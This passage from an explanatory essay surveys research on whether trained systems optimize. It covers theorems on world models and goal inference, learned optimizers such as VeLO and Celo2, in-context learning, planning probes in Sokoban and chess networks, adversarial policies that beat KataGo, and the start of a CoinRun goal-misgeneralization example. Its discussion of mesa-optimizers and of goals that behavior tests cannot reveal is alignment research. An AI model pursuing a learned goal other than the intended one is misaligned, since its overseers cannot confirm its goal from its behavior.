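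The theorem assumes that the agent is reasonably good at every goal up to some depth. For each of these goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

We can find out what such an agent knows by offering it bets. Suppose that a push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. The agent must push the door 100 times, but first it has to choose between two buttons. If it presses red, it succeeds when the door opens at most r times. If it presses blue, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times. The agent is almost sure to succeed with blue when r is 20 and with red when r is 90. As we raise r, a perfect agent switches from blue to red at 70, so we can infer the probability that a push opens the door from the value of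 r at which the agent switches.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. It can't be far off, however, because red wins about 99% of the time when r is 80, and an agent that chose blue would fall far short of the required success rate. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete set of estimates. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error is at most

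$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticky door and a δ of 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.068 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.007 if it can handle goals of depth 10,001. Greater depth can also make up for a low success rate. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent at every goal up to depth 10,001 still lets us estimate the door's probability to within 0.065.

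The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a door jams once in 1,000 pushes, an agent with a δ of 0.1 and goals of depth 101 might act as if the door never jams, or jams once in 200 pushes. This could matter a great deal if the agent later moves to a building where doors jam very often.

Short-sighted agents don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern what happens right after its first action, we can't learn anything useful about the probabilities of different outcomes from even perfect success. To have the best chance of reaching the next room with its first action, an agent only has to know which door is more likely to open, not whether the chances are 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%.

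The researchers also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem proves that a competent agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous look-up table with a good action for every goal and every history would meet all the theorem's assumptions, and we could extract the same world model from the table. So we can't use the theorem to tell Ana from Ben, and it doesn't solve Wentworth's problem.

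Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and that do well only on average. If one bet wins 90% of the time and the other wins 10%, choosing the worse one forfeits 89% of the attainable success. An agent with a regret of 5% can therefore make this mistake at most about 6% of the time. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, which is that the guaranteed error never falls below the agent's average regret, however long the goals are, because an agent can do well on average while knowing nothing about a few parts of the environment.

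Nayebi also covers agents that can't see everything. If two hallways look identical but one ends at a locked door, an agent that does well on bets about what lies ahead must remember which hallway it entered. More generally, its memory must separate any two histories that call for clearly different bets. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track a difference its goals never test. For example, a robot vacuum that has never had to choose between walls and white surfaces doesn't need to track which of them predicts dust.

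### What adapting to change requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents whose goal stays the same while their environment changes. One of its examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. Suppose the doctor has to identify infections, and all the patients on the new ward take a drug that lowers fever. A doctor who knows that infection causes fever will realize that a normal temperature is no longer good evidence that a patient is uninfected, while one who believes that fever causes infection will think the drug cures the patients. Both could have made the same diagnoses on the old ward, because records of how often fever and infection occur together don't show which causes which.

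Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret after every change in a large set, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. This holds even if someone tells the agent what has changed. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. As in the bets with the door, they mix different changes in varying proportions and find where the agent's decision flips. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out what to do after any such change.

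The theorem has exceptions, but only in environments with finely balanced probabilities. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it applies to a diagnosis but not a treatment, though Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction. The more serious limitation is that the agent must cope with a large set of changes, including interference with every relevant variable. An agent that can cope with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model.

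The result also limits what training can achieve, and this limit doesn't depend on weighting all environments equally. If the training data don't show whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection, no learning method can guarantee low regret after all of these changes. The method has to get the answer from somewhere else, such as experiments or a suitable inductive bias.

Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. To reach any goal in the old ward, an agent has to know what each action will lead to, but not whether a patient's infection is causing the fever at that moment. This agrees with Wentworth's guess that new goals are easier to handle than new environments, and it doesn't depend on his view of how trained systems search.

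A tester can't use either theorem to conclude from success in 500 environments that a system will succeed in the 501st. Both theorems assume that the agent does well on a whole set of goals or changes, and they prove what it must have learned about that set. If the 501st environment lies outside the set, the agent may have learned nothing relevant to it.

### Why behavior doesn't reveal a goal

Richens and colleagues describe planning, goal inference and their own method as three versions of one calculation, which uses two of a world model, a goal and a policy to work out the third. A planner works out a policy from a world model and a goal. In goal inference, someone who knows an agent's policy and the world it acts in tries to infer its goal, which also requires an assumption about how well the agent plans. Their method infers the world model from the policy and the goal.

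*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose Carl buys a lottery ticket every Friday. He may want money and overestimate his chances, or he may know the odds and enjoy the suspense. He may even want to lose money and be doing it competently. Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a person's goal into behavior a *planner*. They prove that for any behavior and any goal, some planner produces that behavior from that goal.

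Three pairs of planner and goal fit any behavior. In the first, the planner ignores the goal and always produces Carl's behavior, and Carl cares about nothing. In the second, the planner takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, and the goal gives Carl a point for doing exactly what he does. The third reverses both signs, so Carl loses a point for each thing he does and always picks the worst option. More observation can't rule out any of these pairs, because they make the same predictions as the true pair in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply Everitt and colleagues' theorem on corrupted rewards, which implies that a helper who tries to serve Carl's goal without any assumption about his planner may lose at least half of everything at stake.

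A preference for simplicity doesn't help choose between these pairs of planner and goal, though it does break the tie between learning methods. Applying the planner to the goal produces Carl's behavior, so no pair that fits the behavior can be much simpler than the behavior itself. If the shortest program for his behavior takes a million bits, each of the three strange pairs takes about that many plus a few short instructions. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds almost nothing to its length, so "Carl wants money and plans badly" is about as simple as "Carl wants to lose money and makes the opposite mistakes".

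Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of Carl's biases is. They don't prove this part. As with other results about simplicity, the conclusions depend on using a reasonable programming language.

The behavioral definition of an optimizer is still valid despite this result, because it fixes the score in advance and doesn't refer to the system's goal. A robot vacuum that collects a lot of dust in 500 apartments counts as an optimizer there, but those runs don't show that its goal is to collect dust.

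People judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they tend to make, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. A tester who judges a trained network's goals in the same way relies on assumptions that people developed for judging other people.

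## Experiments on trained optimizers and on models that learn from their prompt

Step 4 of the argument is that a trained system optimizes only in environments like those it was trained in. Researchers can test a version of this by training a system on one range of tasks, running it on another, and looking for the point where it stops beating a baseline. Some of the clearest tests use systems built only to optimize or to learn.

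### Networks that train other networks

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the training program measures the network's *loss*, a score for its errors where lower is better, and computes the *gradient*, which is how much a small increase in each weight would change the loss. An update rule then uses the gradient to change the weights. The simplest rule multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, called the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, a widely used rule, also uses past gradients. People designed both rules by hand.

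A *learned optimizer* puts a small neural network in place of the rule:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - U(g_t, \ldots; \theta)$$

Here φ stands for the weights of the network being trained, g for the gradient, and θ for the weights of the learned optimizer U. The dots stand for other information, such as past gradients or the fraction of the run remaining. To train U, researchers let it train a network for perhaps 2,000 steps and score U by the network's final or average loss. They test slightly altered copies of θ to see which changes improve the score, adjust θ accordingly, and repeat the process with another network.

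An environment here is a network to train and its data. A learned optimizer is an optimizer by behavior in any environment where it reliably lowers the loss. It usually isn't an optimizer by mechanism, because it computes each update directly without comparing alternatives.

*Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) describes several early learned optimizers that were trained on a single image task and generally transferred poorly to others. But hand-designed optimizers also transferred poorly when the researchers chose their settings on one task and used those settings on another.

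### VeLO and where it failed

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this problem by scaling up training. They used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip) to train one optimizer, also called VeLO. Its practice tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. Most practice runs lasted up to 20,000 steps, and a final stage included runs of up to 200,000.

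Without any tuning, VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 small test tasks similar to its training tasks, even though Adam's learning rate was tuned separately for each task. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them. VeLO also matched or beat tuned baselines on some kinds of network it was not trained on, such as object detectors and networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

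Metz and colleagues also published a list of failures:

- **Larger networks.** VeLO kept up with a carefully tuned version of Adam on smaller image networks but fell behind on those with about 300 million and 650 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights it was unstable and did worse than an untuned baseline. Few of its practice networks had even 25 million weights.
- **Longer runs.** On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. With 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind the baseline and also did worse than it had in its own shorter runs.
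- **Continued training.** VeLO had always started from random weights. When it took over a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately.
- **Reinforcement learning.** VeLO had never practiced on tasks where a network learns from rewards. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk. With one training method it walked less well than with Adam, and with another it learned only to stand still.

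VeLO's performance declined gradually as networks grew larger, but it failed abruptly on partly trained networks because every practice run in its training had begun with random weights. The practice runs had varied in length and network size, and VeLO coped with some increase in both.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, classifying photographs, and predicting properties of molecules. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings and measured which reached a target score in the time allowed.

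Adam reached the target on the training data in all four tasks, while VeLO reached it in only one. That task changed with the planned number of steps, the only setting VeLO requires. VeLO reached only the molecule target with the full number of steps, and only the advertisement target with three quarters of that number. On data held back from training, however, VeLO reached three of the four targets and Adam reached one.

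VeLO did worse on training loss, which it had been trained to minimize, than on performance on new data. Rezk and colleagues suggest that stopping early helps on several of the tasks, because a network that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. If so, VeLO did well on new data partly because it was slow to fit the training data. They take the results as evidence that VeLO is less general than its developers claimed. If anything, the comparison favored VeLO, because nobody had tuned the rival optimizers.

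### Better results from much less training

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that VeLO's main limitation was not too little training. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained an optimizer for only 24 hours on a GPU and reported that it beat tuned hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. But Celo had learned when to take large and small steps as well as in which direction, and its developers later found that it failed on large networks.

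Its successor, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), lets the user set the step size. It rescales every update to a standard size, so the learned rule doesn't have to determine how far to move in a network unlike any it was trained on. Celo2 was trained for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8×8-pixel images, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. VeLO's training took 4,000 TPU-months, or nearly three million TPU-hours, though GPU-hours and TPU-hours are not directly comparable.

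Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its practice networks. It reached a lower loss than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with the same amount of tuning. It also trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any of its practice runs, and beat both AdamW and VeLO. On Atari games, where the network learns from rewards, it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO got stuck at much lower scores.

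The image result fits poorly with step 4. VeLO's training included networks of the same type, images from the same collection, and runs of up to 200,000 steps. The test was therefore much closer to VeLO's training than to Celo2's, yet Celo2 did better, which is the opposite of what a simple measure of distance from training would suggest.

Moudgil and colleagues removed parts of a simpler version of Celo2 to find out what its success depended on. They tested each variant by training a small language model. The final loss was 3.81 with the full version, 3.96 without the rescaling, and 4.42 without *task augmentation*, which randomly rescales the weights of the practice networks so that four tasks behave like many. Without task augmentation, the language model gave the correct next piece of text, on average, only a little over half the probability it did with the full version.

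So much of Celo2's performance came from the inductive bias that people built into it. The full version also uses two hand-designed parts. One reshapes each update as Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, does, and the other is AdamW, which updates a small share of the weights. On a language model with 124 million weights, the default form of Celo2 performed slightly worse than Muon, and after one adjustment it almost exactly matched Muon.

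Long runs are difficult because small errors in early updates accumulate. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that standard practice starts every run from random weights, so learned optimizers keep repeating the easy early steps. Their method, ELO, often starts from the best point of an earlier run instead. It also has the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed one at first, then gradually phases out this guidance.

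Huang and colleagues applied ELO to an older learned optimizer. A large image classifier trained with the original version had reached only 32.1% accuracy. With the ELO version, it reached 75.2%, slightly above the 74.0% it reached with AdamW, although the optimizer was still trained on only four tasks with tiny images. ELO also improved Celo2, which then beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights but did worse than Muon at 1.3 billion. They acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across network sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

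Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, further restrict what the network can do. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients, and the learned part only sets how much of each average to use. They trained it on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights, in runs of 160 steps, using less than one GPU-hour.

The trained optimizer was tested in runs of up to 100,000 steps. On BERT-Tiny, a small language model, it reached a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam. Across nine tests on networks that classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations, its average accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 73.8% for Adam. But the 100,000-step result needed a longer memory than the optimizer had in training, which covered only the last 63 steps. With that shorter memory, its loss on BERT-Tiny was 3.82, about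 the same as Adam's.

Choi and colleagues left Adam and their other baselines at default settings, so beating them is less impressive. On a second language model the gain was tiny, 4.25 against 4.27. If the learned optimizer updates every weight, each step takes more than twice as long as with Adam.

| Optimizer | Practice tasks | Hardest test described here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Thousands of varied tasks, up to 200,000 steps | Language model with 8 billion weights | Unstable, worse than an untuned baseline |
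| Celo2 | Four tasks with tiny images, up to 2,000 steps | Language model with 1.3 billion weights | Better than tuned AdamW |
| Celo2 with ELO | Four tasks with tiny images | Language model with 1.3 billion weights | Better than tuned AdamW, worse than Muon |
| Choi and colleagues | Four tiny networks, 160 steps | Small language model, 100,000 steps | Better than Adam at default settings |

### Search problems without gradients

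Other learned optimizers receive only the value at each point they check, as in the original search theorem. *MetaBox-v2* (2025) compares a range of them with classical methods. Learned methods came first on 14 of 16 test functions from the same family as the training functions, often by a wide margin. Classical methods did comparatively better on four other sets of problems, including protein and drone problems. One learned method that had done well on the 16 functions did badly on the protein problems.

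The outcome depends on how much freedom the learned part has. In *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers*, van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026) trained a policy that chooses only which of four established optimizers to run next and for how long, leaving the chosen optimizer to propose points. They trained it on 100 problems, and on 100 new ones it beat each of the four optimizers at all but the smallest budgets. They report that it stayed robust on problem families absent from its training.

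Their setup looks a little like a no-free-lunch theorem, because they selected the problems and the four optimizers together so that no optimizer was much better than the others on average. If the theorem had applied, a policy that switches between the four couldn't have done better either, because nothing it observed would have helped it choose. But in their experiment, the progress of a run did contain useful information, such as whether the current optimizer had stalled. Similar average performance among a few methods is therefore a much weaker condition than the theorem's, which covers all methods.

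Two further results concern narrower tasks. *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers* (2026) reports on learned policies for a mathematical solver. On problems five to ten times larger than those in training, the policies solved every instance and were 1.76 to 12.5 times faster than the best-tuned ordinary version of the solver. For one type of problem, however, their advantage shrank as size increased, because they needed more steps while the ordinary solver needed the same number. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate programs that choose settings for other machine-learning systems. It performed about as well as those programs on kinds of settings it had not been trained on.

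These experiments measure how much useful structure the test tasks share with the practice tasks. They don't test the no-free-lunch theorems, which are already proven. The theorems' average includes a world where every reported gradient has the wrong sign. Adam and Celo2 would both make the loss worse there, and a rule that moves the opposite way would do better. Nobody trains networks in such a world, so no benchmark includes it. Even the most unfamiliar test tasks come from problems that people care about.

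### Learning a line from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given several examples of a task, it can often work out the task and continue the pattern. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and study it in small models where they control every training task.

In the standard setup, each task is a hidden list of numbers w. The prompt contains pairs of an input x and an output y, where y is the weighted sum w·x plus noise. The model has to predict y for a new x. If x is a single number, w is the slope of a line.

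Suppose the training tasks have slopes of 1, 2 and 5, and the prompt contains the (x, y) pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). To predict y when x is 10, a model could choose the training slope that fits best, which is 2, and answer about 20. It could instead fit a line to the examples, which gives a slope of 3 and an answer of 30. The first method is better on the training tasks because it needs fewer examples and is less affected by noise. On a new task with a slope of 3, it keeps giving the wrong answer however many examples the prompt contains.

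In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks while keeping the total number of training sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, their model behaved like the first method and couldn't solve new tasks. With more than about 2,900 tasks, smaller models learned much as they did when every sequence came from a new task.

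Even with 2,900 tasks, the model was trained on each one about 44,000 times. The best strategy for the training tasks was still to learn the list and pick from it, and a model that did this perfectly would have failed on new tasks. The model generalized because it fell short of that strategy and used something closer to line fitting. Its training data supported both methods, so its inductive bias must have determined which one it used, and that bias only took effect when the list was long enough.

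Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained models on several families of functions at once, such as straight lines and sine waves. Given examples from one family, the models identified it and predicted nearly as well as models trained on that family alone. They did badly on functions that combined two families, even though they had been trained on both. So the models could choose between the families in their training data but hadn't learned a general way to fit curves.

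These 2023 results show that new tasks can be easy or impossible for the same model design, depending on how varied its training was. The experiments used small models and artificial data, so they don't show how many kinds of task a modern language model has learned.

### What a prompt cannot do

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein et al., 2025) analyzes when a prompt can make a trained model as good as possible at a new task. It treats the model as an ideal predictor for its training distribution, and the prompt as evidence about which task the model faces.

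Coin flips show how a limit arises. Suppose a model has trained on sequences of flips, each from a different coin, and every chance of heads from 0 to 1 was equally common. After h heads in n flips, the ideal prediction is that the next flip will be heads with probability

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

We can prepare this model for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time by giving it a prompt with 700 heads and 300 tails. It then predicts heads with probability 0.70, and a few more flips hardly change the prediction.

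Now suppose the new task uses two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 90% of the time, the other 10%, and the model doesn't know which it has. The best first prediction is 0.5. If the first flip is heads, the coin is probably the 90% kind, and the best prediction for the next flip rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

No prompt of heads and tails makes the model do this. It predicts 0.5 at first only if the prompt has equal numbers of each. Its prediction after one more head is then 2/3 with an empty prompt, 3/5 with one head and one tail, and closer to 1/2 with longer balanced prompts. The model treats all the flips as evidence about one coin, so a prompt can't teach it that there are two kinds. Further training on the new task could, because it changes the weights.

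The limit applies to a model that is ideal for its training distribution. Raventós and colleagues found that a model can depart from this ideal in a way that helps with new tasks. The coin example therefore doesn't rule out a particular language model learning a particular task from its prompt, but it shows why better performance on the training distribution won't necessarily help.

Training on a wider distribution is another way around the limit. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs to try to approximate Solomonoff induction. An ideal Solomonoff predictor gives some weight to the rule that each block of flips comes from one of two kinds of coin. After enough blocks, the evidence would favor that rule over the single-coin rule.

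Some of the networks' skill at predicting new programs carried over to other kinds of sequences. But a network can be trained only on programs that produce their output in a reasonable time, and it only approximates the ideal predictor. Random programs are also biased toward short rules, so training on them replaces a narrow prior with a much broader one rather than removing the prior.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

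Nobody can list all the tasks in a large language model's training data, so researchers can't easily tell whether a test task is new to it. One solution is to change a rule in a task the model does well. For example, 35 + 48 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, where a column carries at nine. The procedure is otherwise the same, but text on the internet contains far more addition in base 10.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven tasks, each in a usual and an altered form. The tasks included arithmetic in different bases, programming in a version of Python that counts positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the starting squares of the knights and bishops swapped. The models generally did better than chance on the altered versions but consistently worse than on the usual ones. In arithmetic, they did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers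 use, than in bases 9 and 11.

A model that only repeated stored answers should have failed the altered tasks completely, and one that had learned a fully general procedure should have done almost as well as on the originals. The models' performance fell between the two. Base 8 is no closer to base 10 than base 11 is, so the difference in performance between base 8 and base 11 suggests that exposure during training explains part of the drop on altered tasks.

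The gap could also have other causes. A model might misinterpret the changed rule, so Wu and colleagues used separate questions to check for this. It might also have learned the procedure but slip back into the usual rule halfway through, which would still count as a failure in the altered task.

These scores are from 2023 models, and later models could score higher. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to apply an unfamiliar rule one column at a time and check the result.

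## Experiments on game-playing agents: planning, exploitable gaps and changed goals

Games can tell researchers more about why a system fails than a language model's score on base-9 sums can, because researchers can watch everything an agent does after its environment changes. They have found good examples of agents that keep pursuing the goal they learned in training, agents that stop achieving anything, and agents that skillfully achieve something else.

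### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull them, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays Sokoban very well. It learns by trial and error from a reward for each box it pushes onto a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. It has no built-in planning program or model of the game. It has three layers with a memory of earlier steps, and it runs through them three times before each move.

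Good play doesn't prove that the network plans, since a large collection of habits might produce equally good play. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network in three steps.

They first trained *probes*, simple formulas that read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes that read the network's activity did far better than probes that read only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

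The researchers then drew these predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change. The arrows formed connected paths that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path turned out to be blocked, a longer, workable path sometimes replaced it.

Finally, they edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. The researchers changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the way to start. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size. The plans therefore help cause the agent's moves.

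A system that improves its plan step by step should also benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each level, and the plans they read from it kept getting more accurate. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent could solve only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed its first box too early.

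The agent also walks in circles early in some levels, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circles gave the network time to finish its plan, so they replaced each circle with a pause of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then took the same path as before for at least the next 30 steps.

### Levels larger than any in training

The agent had trained only on 10×10 grids with four boxes. The last stage of its network accepts only that grid size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that works on any grid, without retraining the rest of the network.

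The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels (13%) that were more than ten squares long in both directions, and 221 of 486 levels (45%) from the same collection that fit within the original size. The extra size seems to reduce its success rate a lot, although the larger levels may also be harder in other ways. The largest levels it solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as its training levels.

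Another test used long zig-zag corridors, which are hard more because of their length than their complexity. The network solved all of them up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, regardless of how much computing time it had.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of how the network builds its plans, suggests why long routes are difficult. It found that parts of the network's memory each stand for one direction of movement. If the part for "right" is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will go right. The network's weights spread this activity to the next square in the same direction and, less strongly, around corners. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it, so another path can emerge. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

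The researchers then multiplied the weights that spread the activity by 1.4, and the network solved a 40×40 level, 16 times the area of a training level. This is only one level, but it suggests that the planning procedure works on much larger grids and that, without the change, its signal is too weak to sustain a long path. If so, the network may still be planning when it fails on large levels, and these failures are closer to that of the chess engine with the broken feed.

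The 2025 paper claims that this makes the network a mesa-optimizer, and presents the network as proof that such agents exist. The 2024 paper, by many of the same researchers, had concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, score them and pick the best. They had looked for such scores and found none.

The later work found something similar to a score in the strength of each path. But this strength does not account for the path's length, even though the training reward penalizes every step. The agent usually chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Choosing a path this way only loosely fits Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that a mesa-optimizer explicitly represent its objective. The evidence that the agent plans is much stronger than the evidence that it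 is a mesa-optimizer in this strict sense.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, combines a trained network with a search program written by people. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program, so it chose each move after a single pass through its layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate.

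To test whether the network represents the rook's move before it plays the knight's, the researchers made a small change to the board that affected which move was best. They ran the network on the changed board and copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original board. If the network relied only on patterns in the current position, the square where the rook will land two moves later shouldn't be especially important.

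In one of the later layers, replacing the activity at that square made the network less likely to choose the correct move, with an average effect about equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, the largest effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. A probe could also predict the later move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position.

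Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that a chess network looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and evidence that it represents alternative lines of play. But the network handles different kinds of position differently. One component is very important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less important in other puzzles. Good look-ahead in one type of position is therefore weak evidence of good look-ahead in another.

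Even when the look-ahead works, the network can play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but the final layers replaced it. Using tests like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found that look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles.

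In 87% of the puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved.

A preference for safety is sensible in most games, and the puzzle positions probably never came up in training. Sandmann and colleagues calculated that if these positions had come up, the training procedure would have put 93% of its weight on the correct move. The network fails because its training didn't cover these cases, even though its look-ahead finds the answer.

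### Simple opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an *adversary* program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but in the game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

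The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. After blocking this trick, they trained another adversary, which won more than 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. That much search makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of the games. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

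In this failure, KataGo builds a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo lets it capture the whole ring. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

All of this happens through legal moves, with the same board and rules that KataGo trained on, so the environment is identical to training if we compare environments by their rules. It may be very different if we compare them by which positions come up, since self-play probably produced few rings of this kind. Whether KataGo's failure fits step 4 of the argument depends on which comparison we use.

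The theorems don't explain this particular gap either. Any predictable program has some possible opponent that defeats it, but novices can easily learn to avoid the ring trap. A program could therefore avoid it too and still play ordinary games well.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could close the gap. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions, and KataGo then stopped losing to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, using 8% as much computation as the defense had, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also found a new attack that doesn't use a ring, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally take back the stone it needs.

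Next, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. After each round, KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had already faced, as long as it did a little search, but it still lost to new ones.

| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, 2023 version | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
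| Practice from ring positions, 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The defenses do help, since the attackers that face them win 42% or 56% of their games, while the original adversary won 72% even when KataGo used far more search. But people see only slight differences between the ring attacks and find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular rings it practiced on without learning a general rule for protecting rings.

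Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the cause was KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. They trained a professional-level Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself never faces an opponent that exploits a weakness they share.

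### An agent that runs past the coin

Neither KataGo nor the chess network switches to another goal when it fails. The standard example of an agent that does comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies and gets a reward for touching a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere.

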